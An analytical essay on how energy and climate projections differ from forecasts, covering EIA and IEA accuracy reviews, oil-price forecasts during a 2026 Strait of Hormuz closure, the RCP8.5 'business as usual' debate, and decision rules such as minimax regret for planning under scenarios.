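In 2005, Brian O'Neill and Mausami Desai examined EIA's projections of American energy use from 1982 to 2000. The average error was about 4% for projections 10 to 13 years ahead and about half that at shorter horizons. They then split energy use into the size of the economy and energy use per dollar of output. At horizons of ten years or more, EIA had overestimated the first and underestimated the second, each by more than 15%. These errors largely offset each other, because multiplying a factor that is 15% too high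 by one that is 15% too low gives a product only about 2% too low (1.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.98).

This is the same kind of good luck that Agency A had, but on a national scale. Some of the error in energy use per dollar may have come from wrong price assumptions rather than from the model. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, so earlier editions probably assumed higher fuel prices than actually occurred. Expensive fuel encourages people to save energy, so with those assumptions even a correct model would have projected too little energy use per dollar.

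Errors also seem to have cancelled in the 1990s, but in the other direction. According to EIA's 2015 review, editions up to 2000 tended to underestimate economic growth, and the pattern of overestimating energy use began around 1998. If EIA had used the growth that actually occurred, those editions would probably have projected too much energy use. The model underestimated efficiency, but the low growth assumption hid this error.

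Carolyn Fischer, Evan Herrnstadt and Richard Morgenstern dealt with several inputs at once in a 2009 study of 22 years of EIA projections. They used regression, a statistical method that estimates how errors in energy demand vary with errors in inputs such as economic growth, oil prices and the weather. In simplified form,

demand error = *a* + *b* × growth error + *c* × oil price error + *d* × weather error + remainder

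where *a* is the average error that would be left if all three inputs had been right. They found that EIA would still have underestimated total energy demand by about 2% on average. Errors for particular fuels and sectors were larger, up to about 7%, and often kept the same sign for years. A consistent sign is useful to modellers, because it shows them which part of the model to repair first.

This method requires no reruns, but it assumes that a wrong oil price has the same effect in every edition, although EIA changed its model several times during the period. And *a* still includes the effect of any input left out of the equation, so new efficiency standards, for instance, would look like a fault in the model.

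### The World Energy Outlook and solar power

Like EIA, the IEA has projected totals much more accurately than some of their components. Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer of LUT University in Finland studied every World Energy Outlook from 1993 to 2022. In a column for pv magazine, they report that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but that the outlooks greatly underestimated the growth of renewable electricity, especially solar power. Auke Hoekstra had reached the same conclusion about solar in 2019.

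The outlooks' accurate totals were of little use to anyone planning a solar factory. Solar power supplied only a tiny share of the world's energy for most of this period, so even an error of several hundred percent in the solar projection would hardly have changed the total.

The Net Zero scenario of 2022 has the largest solar figure in any of the editions, with 15,500 gigawatts of panels in 2050. Its annual installations peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040 and are lower by 2050. The column gives 593 gigawatts as the total capacity in 2024, but this must be the amount added that year, since the IEA puts annual additions at about 540 gigawatts. Starting from 593 gigawatts, annual installations would have to grow by only 0.6% a year to reach the scenario's peak in 2040.

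The IEA built this normative scenario to show an extremely fast transition, not to predict what will happen, and it is too early to say whether its figure for 2040 is wrong. But if the world installs more than 657 gigawatts a year long before 2040, without trying to reach net zero, the IEA's limits on solar power were too tight. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect annual installations to reach 1,000 gigawatts between 2025 and 2030 and perhaps 3,000 during the 2030s.

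They attribute the scenario's modest solar growth to the structure of the IEA's model. As far as they can tell, the model includes large grid-connected batteries but leaves out those in homes and cars, which could store cheap solar power. It also makes little use of fuels produced from renewable electricity. If they are right, this is model error, and updating the scenario's policies would not fix it.

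However, their explanation concerns projections for 2040 and 2050, so it doesn't show why the IEA missed the growth of the 2010s. Part of that miss was surely scenario deviation, since governments introduced subsidies that earlier editions could not have counted as existing policy. The column does not estimate how much of the miss came from new policies, how much from costs that fell faster than the IEA assumed, and how much from the model itself.

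The LUT researchers also compare the IEA's figures with their own projection of 63,400 gigawatts in 2050, which is about four times as high. The gap shows how far the two models disagree but is not evidence of which is right, and the LUT group has long argued for an energy system that runs entirely on renewables. The comparison with actual installations is much stronger evidence.

### Oil prices before and after the Hormuz closure

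The war that closed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 lets us compare how accurate a forecast and a projection from the same agency remained. The two began with similar oil prices for 2026. The projection, the baseline run in EIA's *IEM Assumptions* (2026), has Brent at $53 a barrel that year, in 2025 dollars. The run's label ends in "d012226a", which suggests that EIA ran it on January 22. Nine days earlier, EIA had forecast $56 in its monthly outlook, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *EIA* (2026).

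In its February forecast, EIA acknowledged that a conflict affecting the strait could reduce oil exports, but it assumed that Iranian production would stay stable. It had to revise its assumptions repeatedly over the following months.

| Month of forecast | Brent in 2026 | EIA's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| February | $58 | Iran's output stays stable |
| March | $79 | Gulf output falls for some weeks, then recovers as shipping resumes |
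| April | $96 | Disruption continues until late 2026 |
| July | $82 | Trade returns to near its pre-war level by the end of the year |
| August | $87 | Severe limits on shipping last through August |
| October | $96 | Limits last until the end of the year |

In March, EIA (2026) warned that its price forecast was "highly dependent" on the assumed length of the war. The July forecast followed a June 18 memorandum between the United States and Iran, after which EIA expected most of the lost production to return by early 2027. In August, EIA raised its Brent forecast to $87 a barrel because of shipping constraints in the Strait of Hormuz (S&P Global, 2026). In September, attacks temporarily shut a Saudi pipeline that exporters had been using to avoid the strait, and by October the forecast was back at its April level.

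If the year ends near EIA's November forecast of $97, the February forecast will have been about 40% too low. Because it was a forecast, the miss counts against it, but one such miss is weak evidence of bad judgement. Suppose EIA had given the closure a 10% chance in February and had known that it would push the average price to $97. The expected price would then have been 0.9 × $58 + 0.1 × $97, or about $62. EIA could have conveyed the danger by publishing a probability of closure, but not through a single price, however well it had judged the risk.

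EIA's April forecast that Brent would average $96 in 2026 now looks almost exactly right, partly because it was too high for the spring and too low for the autumn, and these errors cancelled out. Rigzone's *EIA Boosts 2026 Brent Oil Price Projection to $96* quotes EIA as expecting an average of $115 in the second quarter, followed by a gradual fall. The price averaged $117 in April, $107 in May and $85 in June, or about $103 for the quarter. It then rose again, to $114 in September and, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *EIA, petrol fiyatı tahminlerini üst üste dördüncü ayda da yükseltti*, $124 in October.

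The AEO's $53 is about 45% below the November forecast for the same year, before adjusting for inflation. Judged as a forecast, it was slightly less accurate than the February forecast. Judged as a projection, its error came almost entirely from scenario deviation. Because the price path is an input, that error is not evidence against the model's equations.

No one can test whether $53 was a good estimate of the price without a war, because the war happened. Brent averaged $67 in January, before the fighting began. EIA attributed the increase to bad weather, power failures in Kazakhstan and tension with Iran. That may be right, but at least some of these factors were part of the no-war conditions the baseline was supposed to describe.

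By November, EIA's monthly forecast for Brent in 2027 had reached $86, whereas in the AEO Brent does not pass $75 until the late 2030s. The AEO figures will not be updated until the next edition in 2027, and they are already out of date as a guide to next year's prices. The AEO's comparisons between cases, such as those with and without vehicle standards, have probably aged much better.

In the announcement of the AEO's release on April 8, EIA's administrator called it "not a set of predictions" (EIA, 2026). The same day, BOE Report (2026), a Canadian oil industry news site, wrote that Brent futures "will trade below $70 per barrel through 2030" and that the price was then around $95. Rigzone had called that month's actual forecast a "projection" in its headline. Readers of the industry press could easily have concluded that EIA was contradicting itself.

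### Whether anyone can fault a projection

EIA's reviews give some support to the complaint that calling a projection "not a forecast" lets its author blame every miss on a failed assumption. The reviews list the causes of each miss after the event without measuring them, and such a list can explain away almost any error. EIA also wrote in the 2015 review that its assumptions about oil prices and economic growth "largely determine the overall projection environment". If EIA can blame every miss on those two inputs, it can be held responsible for very little.

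When a projection's assumptions fail, anyone can still test the model by replacing them with the actual values and running it again. If the new result is still far from the outcome, the model is at fault. EIA, which has published its model's code, invites this in the foreword to the 2026 outlook: "We check our work, and you should feel free to do the same."

The result of such a test depends on which inputs the evaluator replaces. If an old EIA projection put solar capacity far too low, an evaluator who reruns the model with the actual tax credits and panel costs may find that it gives about the right answer. An evaluator who updates only the tax credits may find that most of the error remains, because EIA had assumed that panels would stay expensive. Together, these results would show that the model responds sensibly to costs but that EIA misjudged what the costs would be.

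A fair rule would be to replace only the inputs that the agency presented as conditions. For EIA's baseline, that means current laws but not the cost of solar panels or the yield of shale wells, which are EIA's own estimates. Much of the shale and solar misses would then count as EIA's errors, though new subsidies would still account for some of the solar miss.

Reruns also require the old version of the model. EIA revises its model every year, and a modeller who runs the current version with old data benefits from what the team has learned since. Model changes also complicate comparisons between routine forecasts. In March 2026, EIA raised its forecast of American crude production in 2027 by 0.5 million barrels a day and attributed the change to higher prices, but it also switched to a new production model that month.

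Howerton and Lessler suggest getting around this by building a simple substitute for the model in advance that gives its result for any set of conditions. Side cases can serve as a rough substitute. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a baseline with economic growth of 1.7% a year projects energy use of 100 in the target year, and a side case with 2.2% growth projects 106. If growth turns out to be 1.9%, two-fifths of the way between them, the model would have projected about 102.4. If actual energy use is 97, the projection was 3 too high as published and 5.4 too high after allowing for growth. The correction uses only figures the agency published beforehand, so nobody can adjust the answer later. It works only for inputs that have a side case, and the 2026 outlook has none for the oil price.

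The Hormuz crisis will nevertheless offer a good opportunity to test EIA's model. The oil price, a single input, changed enormously for reasons that had little to do with American energy policy, and the AEO made a clear projection that depended on it. With Brent below $70, American crude production declines in nearly all cases until the mid-2030s. In a few years, someone could run the 2026 version of the model with the actual prices and compare the result with actual production. They would also need to supply the prices that oil companies expected at the time. A company that thinks $124 oil will last only until the strait reopens will drill fewer wells than one that expects the price to stay there, and a run that ignored this could make a sound model look wrong.

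## How readers and planners use scenarios that carry no probabilities

Most people who use an outlook read a summary or a chart, take the figures they need, and decide what to study or build. They did not develop the model behind it and will never rerun it to trace an error. Few researchers have examined how people use outlooks in this way. Two of the more detailed studies come from Switzerland, where the government based its national energy strategy on a single scenario.

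### Interviews with researchers and utilities

After Switzerland decided in 2011 to phase out nuclear power, the government commissioned a 900-page scenario study, *Energy Perspectives*, from the consulting firm Prognos. Universities, industry associations and Greenpeace published competing scenarios. Lukas Braunreiter and Yann Blumer wanted to know which of these scenarios energy researchers used, and for what. For their 2018 study, reprinted in Braunreiter's *Contested Futures* (2020), they interviewed 16 researchers from fields ranging from engineering to law. They asked each one to sort cards showing the main Swiss scenario studies into those they did not know, those they had read and those they had used in their research.

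Twelve of the 16 researchers had consulted at least four studies, but ten used only *Energy Perspectives* and another four used it alongside other studies. It contains three scenarios, and those who used it always picked the one behind the national strategy. They chose it for its official status rather than its quality. Several complained that the model was secret and that the modellers refused to give them more information, but one explained that with "the official government data, people usually don't ask any further questions". Another thought Greenpeace's modelling was solid but would not use it, because it "would just not look serious".

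Braunreiter and Blumer divided the users into "divers" and "sailors". The nine divers searched the reports for inputs, such as population or heated floor space, to use in their own models. The six sailors used the published results, often to show that their own field would matter in the future. One sailor wanted to know which interval was most likely. Another was astonished that energy demand in 2050 was "always just a thin black line".

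The first sailor was asking for a probability that the modellers had never calculated. The second sailor had a better case, because a modeller could draw a range around the line to allow for model error without saying how likely the scenario is.

Braunreiter, Marchand and Blumer (2023), in *Exploring possible futures or reinforcing the status-quo?*, report similar interviews with 22 representatives of 20 Swiss electricity utilities. On average, each knew of nine scenario studies, but 13 of the 22 had used three or fewer. Nine interviewees thought that scenarios needed to indicate how likely they were, while one thought that readers should assign the probabilities. Most judged a scenario's credibility by its results, including how well these matched their own expectations. Matching expectations is a poor test of credibility because it leads readers to dismiss the scenarios they could learn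 the most from.

Both samples are small, and the interviewers relied on what people said they did. The utility representatives probably knew more about scenarios than most of their colleagues, since many came from an industry association's list of people interested in the subject. Neither study covered journalists or investors. Braunreiter and Blumer assume that divers are rarer outside research, which would make misreadings more common there.

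### How a condition becomes an expectation

A chart usually shows only a projection's result, while the assumptions are in the text or an appendix. When a designer draws a single line, or makes one of several lines thicker, readers see a path into the future without the assumptions behind it. A government can have the same effect by basing its strategy on one of three scenarios, as the Swiss case shows.

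A scenario's name can also obscure the condition it depends on. "Business as usual" may mean that governments adopt no new policies, that recent trends continue, or that the scenario shows what will happen unless people act. A modeller may intend the first meaning and a reader may assume the third. EIA stopped using the name "Reference case" because of a similar misunderstanding.

The condition behind a scenario's result can get lost when one model's result becomes another model's input. Suppose a government's scenarios put the country's electricity use in 2050 at 80 terawatt-hours if parliament passes an efficiency law and 100 if it does not. An engineer uses the 80 to plan power lines and cites the government as the source, without mentioning the law. An economist then uses the engineer's plan to estimate household bills. The economist's readers would not know that the estimate depends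 on a law that parliament has not passed.

If ten research groups all start from the figure of 80, their results will also agree more than they should, and the figure will look well established. Braunreiter and Blumer warn of such a "cascading effect". Modellers need some figure for electricity use, but they can state the condition it depends on next to it and repeat the calculation with 100.

### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

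The best-known dispute over such a label concerns RCP8.5, the predecessor of the very high emissions pathway SSP5-8.5. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. Researchers published RCP8.5 in 2011, when emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and clean energy was expensive. According to *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026), the researchers chose it from the high end of the available baseline scenarios, at about the 90th percentile. That is a rank among published scenarios, so it does not mean that RCP8.5 had a 10% chance of coming true.

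In the scenario RCP8.5, annual carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use grows fivefold. Later in the century, when oil runs short, companies turn coal into vehicle fuel. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal to support such growth. Other baselines without climate policy had much lower emissions, some as low as in RCP4.5, which many researchers use to represent moderate cuts.

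RCP8.5 described a world without climate policy, which made it one of many possible "business as usual" scenarios. Many users came to treat it as the only one, and as the most likely outcome. Hausfather and colleagues partly blame poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them.

The "business-as-usual" label for RCP8.5 spread to other fields and to the press. *A framework for experimental scenarios of global change in marine systems*, a paper on coral reef experiments, uses it. The Inside Climate News article *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* describes RCP8.5 as both the worst case and a glimpse of a "business as usual" world.

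*Analyzing climate change impacts on health, energy, water resources, and biodiversity sectors*, a South Korean study, describes RCP8.5 as what happens if current emissions continue, although emissions triple in that scenario. This description affects the study's results, because it predicts the effect of policy by comparing damage under RCP8.5 and RCP4.5. If emissions without new policy would have stayed well below RCP8.5, the predicted effect includes preventing damage that would not have happened even without the policy.

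In *Emissions*, published in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters urged researchers to "stop using the worst-case scenario for climate warming as the most likely outcome". They argued that exaggerating the odds of extreme warming makes the problem look unsolvable and could lead to poor planning. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt was less impressed, writing in *BAU wow wow* (2020) that if the only result was that people stopped saying "business as usual", that was fine but "just not very substantive".

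Schmidt suggested judging a scientific criticism by how many papers researchers would have to rewrite because of it, and how thoroughly. By that standard, this criticism matters more for some papers than for others. A physicist who used RCP8.5 to study how ice responds to strong heating can correct the scenario's label and keep the result, but the South Korean comparison would need a different baseline and new numbers.

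In August 2020, Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5. They calculated that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of those in the pathway, according to ICCI's summary, *Emissions To-date Consistent with Worst-Case Scenario for Global Warming* (2020). They expected current and stated policies to keep emissions between RCP4.5 and RCP8.5 from 2030 to 2050. They also expected thawing permafrost and other natural sources that the models left out to add carbon to the air, bringing the world closer to RCP8.5.

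The press release *'Worst-case' CO2 emissions scenario is best for assessing climate risk and impacts* (2020) quotes the conclusion of Schwalm, Glendon and Duffy that "if RCP8.5 did not exist, we'd have to create it". After Hausfather and Peters objected, Schwalm and colleagues maintained in *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020) that the pathway was "neither problematic nor misleading".

The two sides were partly discussing different periods. Schwalm and colleagues recommended RCP8.5 for planning up to about 2050, whereas the strongest objections concern the end of the century. A match over 15 years is weak evidence that coal use will expand for another 80, as the pathway assumes. The permafrost argument supports using the pathway's temperatures, for instance in a study of flood risk, but not its assumptions about the energy system, because carbon from thawing soil would warm the planet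 without anyone burning more coal.

Schwalm and colleagues wanted to use RCP8.5 to explore both risk and "mean outcomes". Using it to explore risk is easier to defend, because engineers routinely test dams against floods that they do not expect. Later work suggests that it is a poor guide to mean outcomes. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* compares SSP5-8.5 with the probabilistic projections from Resources for the Future and puts the chance that emissions in 2100 will be higher than in SSP5-8.5 well below 1%. Those projections rely on expert judgement, but the experts would have to be very wrong for SSP5-8.5 to be a typical outcome.

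### What the newest climate scenarios changed

*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, April 2026) presents seven scenarios for the next generation of climate models. It calls the emissions in SSP5-8.5 "implausible", citing climate policy, recent emissions and cheaper renewable energy. In its new High scenario, governments roll back climate policy and emissions are "as high as plausible". In the Medium scenario, policies stay as they were in 2025.

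The team released the emissions data in September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the old and new scenarios through the same simple climate model.

| Scenario | CO₂ emissions in 2100 (billion tonnes) | Total, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSP5-8.5 (old) | 126 | about 7,600 | 4.7°C |
| High | 55 | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | 34 | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
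| Very Low | −6 | 310 | 1.6°C |

The new set has no baseline without climate policy, so none of its scenarios is an obvious next candidate for the label "business as usual". The names now describe emissions, but "Medium" may still mislead, because many readers assume the middle scenario is the most likely, as they could with the IEA's middle scenario. Van Vuuren and colleagues explicitly warn against this assumption.

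The scenario designers give no probabilities, because these would require subjective judgements on which researchers do not widely agree. They do, however, define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, and they expect the High and Very Low scenarios to be less likely than those in between. A planner can reasonably conclude that High should be used to test a plan rather than to decide its size. Since most climate models will now calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions, their results will also reflect uncertainty about how much carbon land and oceans absorb or release. Hausfather's warming range for High already runs from 2.6 to 4.4°C, so serious warming remains possible without emissions as high as SSP5-8.5's.

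In May 2026, President Trump posted that the United Nations' climate committee had admitted its "own projections (RCP8.5) were WRONG!" He was treating a what-if scenario as a failed forecast. The researchers who designed RCP8.5 had not predicted that it would happen, but many users called it business as usual, which gave their readers a bad forecast and made this mistake easy to make.

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" makes progress hard to measure. Warming in 2100 is about 1.7°C lower under current policies than in RCP8.5. Hausfather and colleagues attribute only about 0.7°C of this to policy and technology, because they start from the average of the published baselines, about 3.5°C, rather than from RCP8.5. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much the world would have warmed without those changes, so the 0.7°C is also a rough estimate.

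### Testing a plan against several futures

Planners can also use scenarios without deciding which is most likely. The oil company Shell began to do so in the late 1960s, according to *European Energy Vision 2060* (Barani, Löffler and colleagues, 2025). In the 1970s, Shell had the managers who would make the decisions help write scenarios, and gradually trained them to think about several futures at once.

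The managers could then ask how a plan would turn out in each future. For example, a refinery that makes money only while crude oil is cheap would do badly in a future with an embargo. The managers can see this weakness without agreeing on the odds of an embargo. The company might then choose a design that can handle other kinds of oil, or delay part of the project until the risk of an embargo is clearer.

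Braunreiter cites the view that scenario planning left Shell better prepared for the first oil crisis than any other oil company. People retell this case because it was a success, so a fair test would also count companies that wrote scenarios and were still unprepared. Shell's experience also may not apply to people who only read scenarios. About half of the Swiss utility representatives thought users had to help develop a scenario to understand its results. Only one described using extreme scenarios to test company strategy.

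Robust decision making, a method developed at the RAND Corporation, uses a computer to run such tests on a much larger scale. The planner lists candidate plans and defines an acceptable result, such as limits on blackouts and household bills. The computer runs every plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions. The planner then looks for what the failures have in common, changes the plan and tests it again.

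Suppose a plan to build gas plants fails in 120 of 1,000 runs, and gas costs more than $8 in nearly all of those 120. The 12% failure rate is not a probability, because the analyst chose which combinations of assumptions to run. But the planner can wait until after the runs to judge likelihood, and then only has to decide whether gas above $8 is likely enough to justify a more expensive plan.

### Minimax regret and expected value

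Minimax regret is a rule for choosing between plans without assigning probabilities to the scenarios. A plan's regret in a scenario is how much worse it does than the best available plan for that scenario. The planner chooses the plan whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, a company can build a large or a small pipeline. The table gives the profit in millions of dollars, with the regret in brackets.

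| | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large pipeline | −60 (80) | 40 (10) | 200 (0) | 80 |
| Small pipeline | 20 (0) | 50 (0) | 80 (120) | 120 |

Under minimax regret, the company would choose the large pipeline, because the worst mistake with it costs $80 million, compared with $120 million in missed profit if the company builds the small one and demand is high. A company that cared only about avoiding a loss would choose the small pipeline, which makes money in every scenario.

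Now suppose the company thinks that low demand has a 30% chance, middle demand 50% and high demand 20%. The expected profits are

large: 0.3 × (−60) + 0.5 × 40 + 0.2 × 200 = 42

small: 0.3 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 47

The small pipeline therefore has the better expected value. If the chance of middle demand stays at 50%, it loses that advantage once the chance of high demand exceeds 22.5%. The regret rule gives the same answer whether the chance of high demand is 20% or 1%.

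This makes the choice of scenarios very important. Suppose the publisher decides that the high scenario is implausible, as climate modellers did with SSP5-8.5, and replaces it with a milder one in which the large pipeline earns $120 million and the small one $70 million. The small pipeline's largest regret falls to $50 million, so the company would now choose it under the regret rule. The company's decision therefore depends on the publisher's view of what is plausible, even though the company has assigned no probabilities.

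Comparing regrets can also help the company find a better plan. Suppose it could build the small pipeline with room for expansion, and earn $0, $45 million or $150 million in the original three scenarios. The largest regret would be $50 million and the expected profit $52.5 million, so this plan would beat both other plans under either rule. Companies often cannot expand so cheaply, but when they can, they may not need to decide which rule is right.

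### Models that explain instead of predict

More radically, Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines* that modellers should stop relying on projections as their main result and instead use their models to explain how the energy system works. They distinguish four kinds of statement a modeller might make about a policy that protects wind investors from risk.

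| Kind | Statement |
|---|---|
| Descriptive | With the policy, the model built 20–50% more onshore wind |
| Predictive | The policy would increase onshore wind capacity by 20–50% |
| Prescriptive | Governments should adopt the policy |
| Diagnostic | The policy lowers interest rates, which makes wind farms cheaper to build |

Elder and colleagues think a model can best support the last kind of statement, the diagnostic one. The first kind concerns only the model, they consider the second inherently unreliable, and the third requires political choices that a model cannot make. A banker can check the diagnostic statement against real loans without knowing anything about the model.

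To reach such an explanation, modellers have to find out why a result occurred. Elder and colleagues cite a study in which nuclear plants with heat storage displaced wind farms, batteries and gas plants. The researchers examined the hourly results and found that the plants stored heat and released it through larger turbines when demand was high. Cheap solar power could then supply electricity in the middle of the day, and there was less need for batteries. Elder and colleagues also want modellers to try to disprove their own explanations by looking for bugs and testing other reasonable inputs and model designs.

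They argue against projections partly because the central run represents the possible futures less well as the number of uncertain variables grows. In the earlier example with three inputs, the chance that all of them would take their middle values was 1 in 8. With ten independent variables, each equally likely to be low, central or high, it is 1 in 59,049. If low, central and high are 0, 0.5 and 1, the average squared distance from the central run is *N*/6 for *N* such variables, so a typical future lies farther from the central run as *N* grows.

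Extreme values also become harder to avoid as the number of variables grows. If 250 independent variables each follow a normal distribution, there is about an even chance that at least one will end up more than three standard deviations from its mean. One such surprise can matter a great deal, as the fall in solar costs did.

The argument is correct about the inputs, but the central result may still be a good estimate. If 100 towns are each equally likely to use 90, 100 or 110 units of electricity, a central run that assumes 100 for every town will almost certainly be wrong about most of them. But if the towns' use is independent, high and low values mostly cancel, and the total has a standard deviation of only about 0.8% around the run's estimate of 10,000.

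If a recession affected every town in the same way, the total could easily be 9,000. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that real variables may be correlated or bounded, and that a model may be insensitive to some of them. The usefulness of the central run therefore depends on which result the reader needs, how the inputs move together, and how many inputs there are.

Explanations alone can't show which of two opposing mechanisms is stronger. Efficient cars, for example, save fuel but also encourage people to drive more, and working out which effect is larger requires calculation. Elder and colleagues don't reject calculation, and they note that complex models can produce surprising insights. They also say they know of no study, including their own, that fully follows their approach, so its benefits remain largely untested.

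### When a planner needs a number

A company ordering a pipeline has to specify its diameter, as a grid operator does the capacity of a power line. They can't determine these figures from an explanation of why demand will grow. Elder and colleagues concede that decision-makers often need straightforward recommendations quickly, and that it may not always be possible to apply their principles strictly.

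A planner needs a best estimate of demand and also needs to know how far demand might depart from it. Suppose one unit of missing capacity costs four times as much as one unit of spare capacity. Adding a unit is worthwhile as long as four times the chance of needing it exceeds the chance of not needing it. The planner should therefore stop adding capacity when the chance of demand exceeding it falls to 20%.

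In the earlier invented example, an agency projected electricity demand of 400, and its past errors had a standard deviation of 10%. Under the normal distribution, demand has a 20% chance of exceeding about 437, so that is the capacity to build. A planner who built for 400 would be short half the time.

The planner could instead apply minimax regret to the range from 355 to 459, the 80% interval in that example. If *k* is the capacity, the largest regret is smallest when the cost of too much capacity at the low end equals the cost of too little at the high end:

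*k* − 355 = 4 × (459 − *k*)

This gives 438, almost the same answer. But if someone adds a scenario with demand of 520, the regret rule raises the capacity to 487, however unlikely that scenario is. If the scenarios had probabilities, a very unlikely one would hardly change the answer. So for an ordinary line or pipeline, where planners have a record of past errors, the best estimate with an interval is the better guide.

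European electricity and gas network operators face this problem on a large scale. Barani and colleagues list three scenarios in the operators' 2022 ten-year plan, one based on national governments' plans and two that limit warming to 1.5°C. Sizing a line to the average of the three would give two-thirds of the weight to scenarios that meet the climate target. The average is therefore not a best estimate, just as equal weights for the IPCC's scenarios were not neutral.

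Elder and colleagues' approach can still improve the number. If a model shows that the highest demand will come from electric heating on cold evenings, the planner knows that forecast errors from years when most homes burned gas may be a poor guide to future ones. The planner can then widen the interval, look for records from places that already heat with electricity, or leave room at the substation for another transformer.
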